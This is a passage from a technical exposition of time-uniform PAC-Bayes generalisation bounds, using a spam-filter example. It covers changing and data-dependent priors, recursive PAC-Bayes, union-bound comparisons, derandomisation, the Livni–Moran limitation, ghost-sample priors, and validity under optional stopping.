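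Maxime Haddouche and Benjamin Guedj developed the same approach at about the same time. Their preprint, *PAC-Bayes with Unbounded Losses through Supermartingales* (2022), appeared four months before the first version of Chugg and colleagues' paper. In the published version, *PAC-Bayes Generalisation Bounds for Heavy-Tailed Losses Through Supermartingales* (2023), they describe the key tool as an extension of Markov's inequality to supermartingales, which is Ville's inequality. They used it for losses with no upper limit, assuming only bounded variance, whereas Chugg and colleagues set out to show that many known bounds share one proof.

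The good event in the proof is that M̄_t stays below 1/δ forever. This event depends on the prior, λ and the data, but not on any posterior. When it occurs, the inequality holds for every pair (t, ρ), including pairs chosen after seeing the data. An analyst can therefore retrain after each message, even with a different algorithm each time, and the resulting posteriors ρ_1, ρ_2, … all satisfy the bound simultaneously with probability at least 1 − δ. Chugg and colleagues give the example of Gaussian process classification, where the posterior over classifiers changes with every labelled point.

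The same reasoning covers a posterior chosen at a stopping time. If the analyst finds the bound disappointing at 1,000 messages, collects 500 more and trains again, the sample size is a random time τ, and the posterior ρ_τ depends on everything seen so far, including the first bound. But (τ, ρ_τ) is still one of the pairs the event covers. If the new posterior is also 5 nats from the prior, the slack at 1,500 messages is 0.053 with the original λ, and the chance that either bound fails remains at most 5%.

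The divergence in each of these bounds is measured from the original prior π, however many times the analyst has retrained. If many small updates leave the posterior 50 nats from π, the bound includes all 50, even if the last update moved the posterior by only one nat. Measuring each update from a more recent starting point would make this term smaller, but it requires a prior that is updated using earlier data.

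### Where the prior must not know the data

Step 2 requires the prior to be independent of the data, because it takes the weights π(h) out of the expectation as constants. If the weights depended on the same data as M_t(h), both could be large together, and the mean of their product could exceed the product of their means. The change of measure in step 4 would still be correct, since it holds for any two distributions on any sample.

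A single toss of a fair coin shows the problem. The rules "always heads" and "always tails" each have risk 1/2. With λ = 0.253, the rule that turns out right has M_1 ≈ 1.126 and the other has M_1 ≈ 0.874. A uniform prior gives an average just below 1 whichever way the coin lands. A "prior" chosen after the toss to put all its weight on the correct rule gives 1.126 every time, so its average does not satisfy the condition for Ville's inequality.

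The violation is much larger with a richer class. After 1,000 messages, the memorising filter ĥ has no training errors and a risk of 1/2, so log M_t(ĥ) is 0.253 × 500 − 8.0, or about 118. If the prior puts all its mass on ĥ, the average of M_t under the prior is about e^118 on every sample, although the mean of that average over samples should be at most 1.

### A prior that learns from past mail

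An analyst can still let the prior learn, provided that it is tested only on losses it has not seen. Suppose the analyst reads s messages and then fixes a new prior π_s. The record F_s determines this prior, so it is a constant as far as the remaining messages are concerned. The process must start again at the same moment:

M_{s,t}(h) = exp(λ[(R(h) − ℓ_{s+1}) + … + (R(h) − ℓ_t)] − λ²(t − s)/8), with M_{s,s}(h) = 1.

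Its average under π_s is a supermartingale from time s onwards and starts at 1. The remaining steps go through, and with probability at least 1 − δ, for all t > s and all ρ,

E_ρ[R] ≤ E_ρ[R̂_{s,t}] + λ/8 + (KL(ρ‖π_s) + log(1/δ))/(λ(t − s)),

where R̂_{s,t}(h) is the average loss of h on messages s + 1 to t. The posterior may depend on all t messages, and the first s messages may also guide the choice of λ. The moment s can itself be a stopping time.

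At a fixed sample size, this is the standard method of sample splitting. *Recursive PAC-Bayes* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) traces it to a 2007 paper by Ambroladze and colleagues, who found that giving up data to build the prior did not always help. In the running case, if the analyst uses 500 of the 1,000 messages to build the prior, the denominator halves. The divergence must then fall from 5 nats to about 1 to match the original slack of 0.063, even with the best λ in each case.

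This calculation assumes that the analyst uses only the new prior. An analyst who also keeps the old bound, or who changes the prior repeatedly, has several supermartingales to control. These are averages with different weights, so one application of Ville's inequality does not cover them all. The analyst can instead divide δ among the priors, apply the inequality to each supermartingale, and add up the failure probabilities. Chugg and colleagues give the prior in force after i changes a share of δ/((i + 1)(i + 2)). The shares add up to at most δ, even if the changes never end, because 1/2 + 1/6 + 1/12 + … = 1.

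In the bound, a smaller share increases log(1/δ) by log((i + 1)(i + 2)), which is 1.8 nats after the first change and 4.9 nats after the tenth. For a neural network whose posterior lies hundreds or thousands of nats from its prior, this is negligible. It matters in the running case, where a switch at message 500 could no longer pay off by message 1,000. Even if the posterior equalled the new prior, the slack would be 0.069. An analyst who plans exactly N changes can use equal shares of δ/(N + 1). (Chugg and colleagues write δ/N, which leaves no share for the starting prior.)

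Haddouche and Guedj extend the idea by choosing a new predictable prior before every observation. They apply each prior only to the next loss, which gives a factor with conditional mean at most 1. The product of these factors is a single supermartingale, so δ need not be divided among the priors. However, every step adds a KL term, and the result bounds the average risk of a sequence of posteriors, one for each observation. It does not bound the risk of the last posterior alone, which is usually the one the analyst wants to use.

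### A theorem that keeps the old losses

Chugg and colleagues also state a stronger result on changing priors, in which the new prior inherits the losses from before the change. It is Theorem 6.5 in the fifth version of their preprint and Theorem 40 in the journal. The prior π_i takes over at time t_i and may depend on everything observed before t_i. The process P_t(h), however, continues to count from the first observation. The theorem says that, with probability at least 1 − δ, for all t and all ρ,

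E_ρ[P_t(h)] ≤ KL(ρ‖π_i) + log((i + 1)(i + 2)/δ),

where i is the number of changes up to time t.

The theorem is false as stated, and the memorising filter gives a counterexample. The hypothesis class is the set of all finite lists of memorised messages, and we assume as before that half of all mail is spam and no message occurs twice. For each list h fixed in advance, P_t(h) = log M_t(h) satisfies the theorem's conditions.

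Now let the prior change once, at t_1 = 1,001, to a distribution that puts all its mass on the list ĥ of spam from the first 1,000 messages. The theorem permits this, because those messages determine ĥ. Choose ρ equal to the new prior, so that the divergence is zero. At t = 1,001, whatever the new message is, the left-hand side is at least

0.253 × (1,000 × 0.5 − 0.5) − 8.0 ≈ 118.

The right-hand side is log(6/0.05), about 4.8, so the inequality fails on every sample. Under the theorem, it should fail on at most 5% of them. The corresponding risk bound would put the filter's error rate on new mail at about 5%, when the true rate is 50%.

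The proof in Chugg and colleagues makes a mistake about how the averaged process starts. For each fixed h, exp(P_t(h)) does have mean at most 1 at time t_i, and the average under π_i is a supermartingale from t_i onwards. But the proof then applies the main theorem to this average, and the theorem requires the average itself to have an initial mean of at most 1. That doesn't follow when π_i was chosen using the same losses that P_t(h) counts, because π_i can favor hypotheses for which exp(P_t(h)) is already large. In the counterexample, the average starts at e^118 or more.

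Restarting the process repairs the theorem. If the analyst fixes π_i at time s_i, using only the record up to then, the corrected statement is that, with probability at least 1 − δ, for all i, all t > s_i and all ρ,

E_ρ[P_t(h) − P_{s_i}(h)] ≤ KL(ρ‖π_i) + log((i + 1)(i + 2)/δ).

Subtracting P_{s_i}(h) removes the old losses, so each averaged process starts at 1. The rest of the original proof, including the division of δ, works unchanged. The memorising filter is no longer a problem because it is now tested on new mail, where its empirical risk is close to one half.

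The journal's page for the article showed no erratum in March 2026. The error doesn't affect the main theorem, which fixes its prior in advance.

### Using the old losses legitimately

Restarting loses information, and Seldin compares the usual practice to a leaky pipeline. Each time a posterior becomes the next prior, the bound no longer accounts for how much data went into it. It then treats a prior trained on 50,000 examples the same as one trained on 50.

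Wu and colleagues, among them Seldin, found a way to recover some of this information. Split the data into two blocks. Start with a prior π_0 that uses no data, build π_1 from the first block, and build the final posterior ρ from both. For a number γ chosen before seeing the second block, write

E_ρ[R] = (E_ρ[R] − γE_{π_1}[R]) + γE_{π_1}[R].

In the last term, π_1 is a posterior relative to π_0. Since a posterior may depend on any of the data, both blocks can be used to bound its risk, with KL(π_1‖π_0) as the complexity term. In the bracket, called the excess loss, π_1 is the prior for ρ, so only the second block can be used, and the complexity term is KL(ρ‖π_1). The bound therefore includes the losses from the first block again, but each loss is compared with a prior that was fixed before it arrived.

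With more blocks, the same decomposition applies to π_1, and so on back to π_0. The bound at each stage is a bound on that stage's excess loss plus γ times the previous stage's bound, so early errors contribute less as the recursion proceeds. Wu and colleagues give each of the T stages a failure probability of δ/T.

The method needs a bound that tightens when the excess loss has a small variance. If the old and new filters usually make the same mistakes, the difference between their losses varies little, but Hoeffding's lemma uses only the range, which for γ = 1/2 is 1.5, compared with 1 for a single loss. In the running case, suppose the analyst splits the data in half, moves 5 nats from π_0 to π_1 and 1 nat from π_1 to ρ, and uses Hoeffding's lemma throughout. The excess loss then adds 0.103 of slack and the old risk adds 0.033, for a total of 0.136, more than twice the 0.063 of the direct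 bound. Wu and colleagues avoid this by splitting the excess loss into 0–1 variables and using a tighter inequality for each one.

The method was tested on randomised neural networks with MNIST, a set of 60,000 training images of handwritten digits. One of the competing methods, from Mhammedi and colleagues in 2019, also uses excess losses, which it measures against a single reference rule trained on the first half of the data.

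| Method on MNIST | Training error | Test error | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior that uses no data | 0.343 | 0.335 | 0.457 |
| Prior from half the data | 0.377 | 0.371 | 0.408 |
| Prior from half the data, with excess loss | 0.157 | 0.151 | 0.192 |
| Recursive, 2 blocks | 0.143 | 0.139 | 0.321 |
| Recursive, 4 blocks | 0.112 | 0.109 | 0.203 |
| Recursive, 8 blocks | 0.101 | 0.097 | 0.158 |

With eight blocks, the first contains only 469 images and the last contains 30,000. The second stage moves furthest from its prior, by about 1,800 nats, while the last moves about 18. The bound after the first stage is poor, at 0.612, but it is halved seven times by the eighth stage and so contributes only 0.005 to the final bound.

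The recursive method gives the lowest bound in the table, though mainly because it finds a better predictor. Its bound is 0.057 above its training error, compared with 0.035 for the half-split method with excess loss. On Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of clothing images, the two differences are almost equal, at 0.061 and 0.062. With only two blocks, the recursive method has a much worse bound than the half-split method on both sets, even though its test error is lower.

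Wu and colleagues' theorem assumes independent data and a sample size fixed in advance. They say earlier martingale work, including Chugg and colleagues', changes the posterior but keeps the prior fixed, and they suggest combining it with their own method. The restarted supermartingale shows how this could work, since each stage of the recursion uses a prior fixed before that stage's losses arrived. Wu and colleagues leave open how well the recursion performs when data arrive in a stream and the analyst can't choose the block sizes.

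## Why is no union bound over hypotheses needed?

The standard way to get a guarantee for a hypothesis chosen from the data is a union bound, which allows each hypothesis a small positive probability of failure, with these probabilities summing to at most δ. The PAC-Bayes proof uses no such sum, and it couldn't for a class with continuous parameters, because uncountably many positive numbers always sum to infinity. Both arguments work for a countable class, so that is the best setting for comparing them.

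### Two proofs for a countable class

Let π be a prior on a countable class, and let M_t(h) be the supermartingale built from the risk gap of h. The union bound applies Ville's inequality separately to each hypothesis, with the threshold 1/(π(h)δ). The process M_t(h) ever reaches this threshold with probability at most π(h)δ, and adding up over the class gives

P(M_t(h) ≥ 1/(π(h)δ) for some h and t) ≤ Σ π(h)δ = δ.

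After taking logarithms and dividing by λt, we have, with probability at least 1 − δ, for all h and all t ≥ 1,

R(h) ≤ R̂_t(h) + λ/8 + (log(1/π(h)) + log(1/δ))/(λt).

Seldin proves the fixed-sample version under the name "Occam's razor bound" and describes δ as a budget that the analyst may divide unevenly among the rules. The larger a rule's share, the narrower its margin. With equal shares, the bound for each of the 148 word rules may fail with probability 0.034%.

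The mixture proof applies Ville's inequality only once, to the average M̄_t = Σ π(h)M_t(h). The union bound turns out to be a consequence of it. Suppose that the union bound fails, so that some rule h has π(h)M_t(h) ≥ 1/δ at some time t. Every term of the average is nonnegative, and therefore

M̄_t ≥ π(h)M_t(h) ≥ 1/δ.

So if some π(h)M_t(h) reaches 1/δ, M̄_t does too. By Ville's inequality, M̄_t reaches 1/δ with probability at most δ, so the probability that some π(h)M_t(h) reaches 1/δ is also at most δ. This proves the weighted union bound without adding up failure probabilities.

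The converse inclusion is false. If all 148 processes equal 20, their average is 20, but each term π(h)M_t(h) is only 0.135. For the same δ, the mixture proof excludes a larger set of samples than the union bound does, and it yields more inequalities on the remaining samples.

These extra inequalities concern posteriors that spread their weight. If ρ puts all its weight on one rule h, then KL(ρ‖π) = log(1/π(h)), and the two proofs give the same bound. For any other ρ, an analyst who has only the union bound can average it over ρ, which puts the average of log(1/π(h)) in the numerator. The PAC-Bayes bound has the divergence there instead, and Seldin splits the divergence into two parts:

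KL(ρ‖π) = E_ρ[log(1/π(h))] − H(ρ).

Here H(ρ) = E_ρ[log(1/ρ(h))] is the entropy of the posterior, which is zero when ρ is concentrated on a single rule and log k when ρ is uniform over k rules. The complexity term from the mixture proof is smaller than the one from a union bound by exactly H(ρ).

### An example with 1,024 rules

Suppose the word list has 1,024 entries, with a uniform prior, n = 1,000 and δ = 0.05. If an analyst puts the whole posterior on one rule, its divergence from the prior is log 1,024 = 6.93 nats and the slack is 0.070. If 256 of the rules do well, the analyst can instead spread the posterior evenly over them, which lowers the divergence to log 4 = 1.39 nats and the slack to 0.047. Averaging the union bound over the same 256 rules would still give a slack of 0.070.

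These figures assume that the analyst set λ in advance for each case, at 0.282 for one rule and 0.187 for the spread posterior. If λ were 0.282 in both cases, the spread posterior would have a slack of 0.051, so most of the reduction in slack would remain.

The 256 rules make more mistakes on average than the best of them, so the saving has to outweigh this loss in accuracy. Spreading over all 256 gives a smaller bound than using only the best rule if their average empirical risk is less than about 0.024 higher, or 24 more mistakes in 1,000 messages.

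If we replace each rule with 1,000 near-copies, the class grows to 1,024,000 rules, although it can do hardly anything new. For example, one copy of the "lottery" rule might ignore messages that are exactly 412 words long, and another might ignore those that are exactly 413 words long.

| Posterior | Divergence (nats) | Slack |
|---|---|---|
| One of the 1,024 original rules | 6.93 | 0.070 |
| Even spread over 256 original rules | 1.39 | 0.047 |
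| One of the 1,024,000 copies | 13.84 | 0.092 |
| Even spread over the 1,000 copies of one rule | 6.93 | 0.070 |
| Even spread over all the copies of 256 rules | 1.39 | 0.047 |

The KL divergence from the prior increases by log 1,000, or 6.9 nats, for a posterior concentrated on one rule. It stays the same for a posterior spread over a quarter of the class, because that posterior still covers a quarter of the prior's mass.

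The union bound is loose here because the copies fail together. If a sample makes the "lottery" rule look better than it is, it does the same for all 1,000 copies, and the union bound counts this one event 1,000 times. Seldin makes the general point that similar rules tend to look better than they are on the same samples, so the number of rules alone isn't what matters. The union bound is nearly tight when the rules' errors are independent. If 1,024 independent rules each fail with probability 0.05/1,024, at least one fails with probability 4.9%, close to the union bound's 5%.

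A thousand copies of a hypothesis, each with weight 1/1,024,000, together contribute almost exactly as much to the mixture as the original did with weight 1/1,024. The average M̄_t therefore hardly changes, and neither does the bound for a posterior that gives the copies equal weight.

### Markov's inequality would do as well

Averaging over the prior and then changing the measure makes a union bound over hypotheses unnecessary, even without Ville's inequality. At a fixed sample size n, the average M̄_n has mean at most 1, so by Markov's inequality it reaches 1/δ with probability at most δ. The change of measure then gives Catoni's bound for all posteriors at once.

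Seldin proves the fixed-sample theorem this way and stresses that Markov's inequality applies to "a single random quantity", the average over the prior. The change of measure relates every posterior to that quantity, and Seldin describes it as the replacement for the union bound. The inclusion of events shows that, in a countable class, averaging alone is enough for posteriors on single rules. The change of measure is also needed for posteriors spread over several rules and for continuous classes.

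Ville's inequality only extends the PAC-Bayes bound to all sample sizes simultaneously. It does the same for a bound proved with a union bound over hypotheses, as the first proof above shows.

### Guarantees for a single predictor

The divergence from picking one of many near-copies grows without limit as their number does, so a single predictor has infinite divergence from a continuous prior. Yet most people who train a neural network want to use that one network rather than draw new weights for each input. The usual remedy is to centre a Gaussian posterior on the trained weights. However, *PAC-Bayes, MAC-Bayes and Conditional Mutual Information* (Grünwald, Steinke and Zakynthinou, 2021) points out that the randomised network may make many errors on the training data even when the trained network makes none.

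One way to recover a deterministic predictor is to take a weighted majority vote of the hypotheses. In a two-class problem, the vote errs only when rules with at least half the posterior weight err. Seldin applies Markov's inequality to the weight of the erring rules and concludes that the vote's risk is at most 2E_ρ[R]. A bound of 0.163 for the randomised filter becomes 0.326 for the vote, even though voting usually improves accuracy. The factor of 2 ignores how independent errors cancel out. Applying Markov's inequality to the square of the erring weight instead bounds the vote's risk by four times the probability that two rules drawn independently from ρ both err on the same message. If every rule had a risk of 0.163 and their errors were independent, this bound would be 4 × 0.163², or about 0.106.

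A second approach is to draw one rule from the posterior and keep it. Suppose that a procedure fixed in advance turns each sample of n messages into a posterior ρ, and the analyst then draws h from ρ. Divide M_n(h) by the density ratio (dρ/dπ)(h). When we average over the draw, the ratio cancels and leaves at most M̄_n, which has mean at most 1. Markov's inequality, applied to the sample and the draw together, gives with probability at least 1 − δ

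R(h) ≤ R̂_n(h) + λ/8 + (log (dρ/dπ)(h) + log(1/δ))/(λn).

Researchers call this a disintegrated bound, and *A General Framework for the Practical Disintegration of PAC-Bayesian Bounds* (2021) develops it in general form. The bound replaces the KL divergence with the log-ratio of ρ to the prior at the sampled hypothesis. The average of this log-ratio under ρ is the KL divergence.

In the example with 1,024 original rules, the ratio of posterior to prior probability is 4 for each of the 256 good ones. A rule drawn at random from the 256 therefore has a slack of 0.047, whereas the one with the lowest empirical risk has a slack of 0.070. The random draw makes no further use of the data, so it adds no selection. With Gaussians, the log-ratio depends on the draw. If prior and posterior have the same spread and their divergence is 5 nats, the log-ratio has mean 5 and standard deviation 3.2.

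Unlike the PAC-Bayes bound, the bound for a single draw does not cover all posteriors at once. It also covers only one draw, so an analyst who redraws until the result looks good is selecting again and loses the 95% guarantee.

A third approach gives a guarantee for the centre of the posterior, which is usually the network that someone actually trained. If the loss is convex in the parameters, Jensen's inequality makes this easy, since the risk at the mean is at most the mean risk. Neural networks don't have convex losses. For these, Lemire Paquin, Chaib-Draa and Giguère (2026), in *Smoothness-Based Derandomization of PAC-Bayes Bounds*, start from an identity. Write h̄ for the predictor whose parameters are the posterior mean. Then

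R(h̄) = R̂_n(h̄) + E_ρ[R − R̂_n] + Ω,

where Ω = (R(h̄) − E_ρ[R]) − (R̂_n(h̄) − E_ρ[R̂_n]).

The PAC-Bayes bound controls the middle term. Each bracket in Ω is the difference between the loss at the centre and the average loss around it, first on new data and then on the sample. Lemire Paquin and colleagues call this difference the Jensen gap. Using the centre adds only the amount by which the gap on new data exceeds the gap on the sample, so a curved loss surface does no harm if the sample reflects the curvature accurately.

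To bound Ω, Lemire Paquin and colleagues consider Gaussian posteriors with a fixed standard deviation σ, centred within a fixed distance of the origin. The resulting terms shrink like 1/√n and grow with σ and with the curvature of the network and the loss. A narrow posterior therefore keeps Ω small but has a large KL divergence from a fixed prior. They point out that all their extra terms vanish as the sample grows, unlike those of a 2020 method by Banerjee and colleagues, which relies on the margin by which a network scores the correct class above the others.

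The method needs a smooth loss, which excludes the 0–1 loss. It also needs a bound on Ω that holds for all centres at once, a kind of uniform guarantee that the PAC-Bayes argument avoided. The proof gets this bound from the Rademacher complexity of the family of Jensen gaps, which measures how well functions in the family can fit random signs. A union bound then combines the bound on Ω with the PAC-Bayes bound. Each is allowed failure probability δ/2, which adds log 2, or about 0.7 nats, to the PAC-Bayes term.

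### A learnable class that PAC-Bayes cannot certify

Randomising doesn't always make the divergence manageable. In *A Limitation of the PAC-Bayes Framework*, Livni and Moran (2020) found a very simple class for which every successful learner sometimes has a very large divergence from every prior. For example, each hypothesis could be a filter that flags a message if its number of links exceeds a cutoff k. The number of links runs from 1 to N, and some cutoff makes no mistakes.

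This class is easy to learn, since the learner can pick any cutoff that fits the sample. Such a cutoff can have risk above ε only if no training message fell in a stretch of counts that lies next to the true cutoff and has probability at least ε. There is one such stretch on each side of the true cutoff, and each contains no training message with probability at most (1 − ε)ⁿ. Nineteen messages are therefore enough for a risk of at most 1/4 with probability at least 99%, however large N is.

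Livni and Moran prove that no PAC-Bayes bound can match this when the counts range over all positive integers. For any learning algorithm, sample size and number B, there is a distribution on which some cutoff makes no mistakes, but with probability at least 1/16 over the sample, either the divergence exceeds B or the randomised predictor has risk above 1/4. The same distribution works for every prior, even one that depends on that distribution.

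In this statement, the algorithm must come before the distribution. If we fix the distribution of the counts first, a few well-placed cutoffs approximate all the others, and a uniform prior on those few gives a useful bound for any N. So no single distribution is hard for every algorithm, and the proof has to construct one for each.

It does so with Ramsey theory, the branch of combinatorics that finds regular patterns in large structures. If N is large enough, there is a large set of counts on which the algorithm's output depends almost entirely on the order and labels of the training counts, and hardly on their numerical values. The hard distribution is uniform on this set, with the true cutoff in the middle. A successful learner must switch from "pass" to "flag" somewhere, so its probability of flagging must jump at one of the training counts. If that count moves while the order stays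 the same, the jump moves with it. That count has many possible positions, each with its own posterior, and no prior can be close to most of these posteriors. The divergence grows roughly like the logarithm of the number of positions.

*The Bayesian Stability Zoo* (2023) extends the limitation to other classes. The Littlestone dimension of a class is the number of mistakes an adversary can force on the best learner that predicts one label at a time. Any class with infinite Littlestone dimension contains arbitrarily long sequences of cutoffs, so it has the same limitation.

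The NeurIPS meta-review of *A Limitation of the PAC-Bayes Framework* (2020) records two objections from the reviewers. The first was that the paper analysed a PAC-Bayes bound far from the tightest available. Livni and Moran replied that a tighter bound due to Matthias Seeger can fail too, which is plausible, since the theorem concerns the divergence itself. The limitation also applies to the time-uniform bound of Chugg and colleagues, because it contains the same divergence. The second objection was that a one-dimensional problem has little practical interest. The reply was that the result covers any class that contains the one-dimensional cutoffs, such as linear classifiers in higher dimensions.

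A more serious reservation is the mild dependence on N, which Livni and Moran call perhaps the biggest caveat of their result. They show that the sample size a PAC-Bayes bound needs must grow at least like log* N, the number of times one must take the logarithm of N to bring it down to 1. With base-2 logarithms, this is at most 5 for every N up to 2^65,536. They leave open whether a sample size of about log* N would be enough.

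A simple prior for the link filter also does well in practice. Let π(k) = 1/(k(k + 1)), and suppose the analyst chooses the smallest cutoff that fits the sample. If the true cutoff is one million, the divergence is at most 27.6 nats, and with a suitable λ the slack at 1,000 messages is at most 0.124. For the slack to reach 1/4, the true cutoff would have to be about 3 × 10²⁶. For each distribution, the divergence under this prior has a fixed upper limit, and the bound becomes as small as the analyst likes with enough messages. The theorem rules out a single sample size that is sufficient for every distribution.

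### A prior that depends on shuffled data

Grünwald and colleagues avoid the limitation by letting the prior depend on the training data in a restricted way. They use a ghost sample from older learning theory, a second sample that exists only in the proof. All 2n messages are drawn independently from the same distribution and grouped into n pairs. A fair coin flip for each pair determines which message goes into the training sample and which into the ghost sample. The prior may depend on all 2n messages, but not on the coin flips.

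A simple version of the argument follows the same steps as before. For a fixed h, the ghost loss minus the training loss in one pair is either d or −d with equal probability, for some d between −1 and 1. The mean of its exponential is (e^(λd) + e^(−λd))/2, which is at most e^(λ²/2). Once we know the pairs, the prior is a constant, so we can average over it as usual. The change of measure and Markov's inequality then apply, and Jensen's inequality lets us average over the ghost sample inside the exponential. With probability at least 1 − δ, for all ρ,

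E_ρ[R] ≤ E_ρ[R̂_n] + λ/2 + (K + log(1/δ))/(λn),

where K is the divergence KL(ρ‖π) averaged over the ghost sample.

For the link filter, suppose the learner places its cutoff at one of the training counts or below all of them. There are then at most 2n + 1 possible cutoffs for the 2n messages, and a uniform prior on these gives K ≤ log(2n + 1). At n = 1,000 this bound is 7.6 nats, whatever N is. With the best λ, the slack is 0.146, twice the slack from an ordinary prior with the same divergence, because a difference between two losses has twice the range of a single loss.

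The same idea works for every class with a finite Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension d, the largest number of inputs that the class can label in all possible ways. For the cutoffs, d = 1. Grünwald and colleagues show that K is at most d log(2n) for a suitably chosen empirical risk minimiser. The classical VC proof also reduces an infinite class to the finitely many ways it can label a sample, but then takes a union bound over them. Seldin contrasts the VC bound, whose complexity term is fixed by the whole class in advance, with the PAC-Bayes bound, whose complexity term depends on the posterior the learner chooses.

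This kind of prior also covers a single deterministic predictor with continuous parameters. Given the pairs, there are only 2ⁿ possible training samples, so a deterministic algorithm has at most 2ⁿ possible outputs. A uniform prior on these outputs gives K ≤ n log 2, which is finite but too large to be useful without further structure. If we choose the best prior for the algorithm and average K over the training sample too, we obtain the conditional mutual information, which measures how much the output reveals about which message of each pair was in the training sample. The memorising filter reveals this for every pair that contains spam. Three quarters of the pairs do, so its conditional mutual information at n = 1,000 is about 520 nats. The bound is then above 1, which is consistent with the filter's risk gap of one half.

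Grünwald and colleagues prove a theorem that allows the slack to shrink faster than 1/√n in expectation when the problem is favourable, but its constants are large. With δ = 0.05, one term of the high-probability version exceeds 1 until the sample reaches about 270,000 observations.

The ghost-sample argument also requires independent data and a sample size fixed in advance. The prior depends on all n training messages, including those that arrive after the analyst first looks at the data, so the usual proof that M̄_t is a supermartingale does not apply. Markov's inequality then gives the guarantee at only one sample size.

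## What does validity at every sample size buy?

The bound with the ghost-sample prior holds at one sample size named in advance, as Catoni's original theorem does. The supermartingale bound holds at all sample sizes together. The two guarantees differ in where the words "for all" stand:

- Fixed-sample: for each n, with probability at least 1 − δ, the inequality holds at n for all ρ.
- Time-uniform: with probability at least 1 − δ, the inequality holds for all t and all ρ.

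In the fixed-sample statement, each n has its own set of unlucky data sequences, which has probability at most δ. A sequence that is lucky at 1,000 messages may be unlucky at 1,001 or 40,000, so the probability of being unlucky at some sample size can be much larger than δ, and for Hoeffding's bound it is usually 1.

### Rechecking a fixed-sample bound

Suppose a rule that flags messages with an odd number of characters errs on half of all mail, independently from one message to the next. An analyst who doesn't know this computes Hoeffding's upper bound on the error rate, R̂_t(h) + √(log(1/δ)/(2t)), after every message. As soon as the bound drops below 0.5, the analyst stops and announces that the rule beats a coin toss. This announcement is false, but an analyst who keeps checking will eventually make it with probability 1.

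This follows from the law of the iterated logarithm. If the losses are independent and identically distributed with variance σ² > 0, the summed gap S_t = t(R(h) − R̂_t(h)) satisfies, with probability 1,

lim sup S_t / √(2σ²t log log t) = 1.

S_t returns close to the curve √(2σ²t log log t) infinitely often. Hoeffding's bound fails whenever S_t exceeds √(t log(1/δ)/2), which is a constant times √t. Since log log t grows without limit, the curve eventually rises above any constant times √t. The bound therefore fails at infinitely many sample sizes, and choosing a smaller δ delays these failures but doesn't prevent them.

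A cruder argument shows why the failures happen. Suppose the analyst checks only at sample sizes t_1, t_2, …, each the square of the one before. The first t_k losses can lower the sum at t_{k+1} by at most t_k = √t_{k+1}. By the central limit theorem, the new losses add more than (c + 1)√t_{k+1} with a probability that approaches a positive constant. The blocks of new losses don't overlap, so the sum has infinitely many independent chances to exceed c√t, and with probability one it does so at some of the checks.

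For the useless rule, the curve overtakes Hoeffding's margin only when log t exceeds 1/δ = 20, at about 485 million messages, but false announcements start much earlier. At a single sample size around 1,000, the bound fails for this rule with probability of about 0.7%, below the allowed 5% because Hoeffding's inequality is conservative. Under a standard approximation by Brownian motion, the chance of at least one failure between t = 100 and t = 10,000 is about 10%, and it rises to about 22% by 10 million messages.

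A PAC-Bayes bound has the same weakness. Suppose the analyst has 148 useless rules with independent errors and computes Catoni's bound after every message, using the best λ for that sample size. For a posterior on a single rule, the slack is 2.0/√t. The same approximation gives a roughly 15% chance that the bound falsely certifies at least one rule at some point between 100 and 10,000 messages. The chance is below 1% at any single sample size in that range.

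With a fixed λ, the limit on S_t is a straight line in t instead of a multiple of √t. In the running case, the line is 31.6 + 0.0316t, which grows faster than √(t log log t). Ville's inequality guarantees that the chance that any of the 148 rules receives a false certificate at any sample size is at most 5%.

### Stopping, extending and choosing the date

A time-uniform bound is valid at every stopping time, because its good event covers every t, including the one at which the analyst stops. Conversely, a bound that is valid at every stopping time is time-uniform. To see this, let τ be the first sample size at which the bound fails for some ρ. This is a stopping time, because the risks are constants and the data up to t determine whether a failure has occurred, although an analyst could not use it as a stopping rule without knowing the risks. The bound therefore fails at τ with probability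 at most δ, so the probability that it ever fails is also at most δ. Chugg and colleagues accordingly use "time-uniform" and "anytime-valid" as synonyms for probability statements of this kind.

Suppose that the filter's average empirical risk stays at 0.10 as mail arrives, that its posterior stays 5 nats from the prior, and that the analyst set λ for 1,000 messages. The slack after t messages is 0.0316 + 31.6/t. If the analyst needs a certified risk of at most 0.20, the study can end after 463 messages instead of 1,000. If the requirement is 0.15, the bound is still 0.163 at 1,000 messages, but the analyst may extend the study and will reach the target at about 1,720. The analyst cannot certify a risk of 0.13 with this λ, because the slack never falls below 0.0316.

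The data may also determine the date indirectly. A mail provider might launch the filter when complaints about the old one reach a certain level, or an auditor might ask for a certificate in the week with the most spam. Either date depends on the same messages that enter the bound, so a time-uniform guarantee covers it but a fixed-sample one doesn't.

The date doesn't have to be a stopping time. When the messages come from one distribution, the risk E_ρ[R] is the same at every t, so an analyst can compute the upper bound for one posterior at every past sample size and report the lowest. Nobody can know at the time that a bound will be the lowest, but the reported bound is still valid because all the inequalities hold on the same event.

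### Observations and training steps

In all these statements, t counts observations. Training steps are a different matter, and the two are easy to confuse because people monitor both.

Suppose that a neural network trains for 200 passes over the same 60,000 images, and that the analyst computes a PAC-Bayes bound after each pass and keeps the network with the smallest one. This produces 200 posteriors but only one sample. Catoni's fixed-sample theorem already covers every posterior at that sample size, so the repeated checks are harmless and need no correction. The fixed-sample guarantee lapses only if the analyst reacts to the results by collecting more images. (When a model trains on a stream and uses each observation once, steps and observations advance together, and the distinction disappears.)

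Checkpoint selection, the choice among saved versions of a model, is a common motivation for time-uniform bounds. *Anytime PAC-Bayes for Constrained Density-Ratio Networks Under Covariate Shift* (Enabe and Provasi, 2026) argues that a fixed-sample bound becomes invalid as soon as someone inspects intermediate quantities to choose a checkpoint. This is correct if later checkpoints have seen more data. If all the checkpoints were trained on one fixed sample, a fixed-sample PAC-Bayes bound remains valid after the choice because it holds simultaneously for all posteriors.

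Their setting also contains a kind of selection that neither guarantee covers. Under covariate shift, the inputs a model receives in use have a different distribution from the training inputs. Enabe and Provasi correct for this by multiplying each loss by a density ratio, estimated by a second neural network, that measures how much more common the input is in use than in training. Their theorem covers all sample sizes and all posteriors, but it takes the density ratio as given. An analyst who also picked the best-looking ratio network on the same sample would be changing the loss function itself, and would need a further correction. More data for the bound does not remove the bias from a wrong ratio, which Enabe and Provasi account for in a separate term.

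The bound holds at every sample size, but only for samples that begin with the first message. An analyst may choose when to stop, but may not drop a bad week from the middle or move the starting point after seeing the data. Each starting point has its own supermartingale, and one application of Ville's inequality controls only one of them.

### What a fixed λ costs

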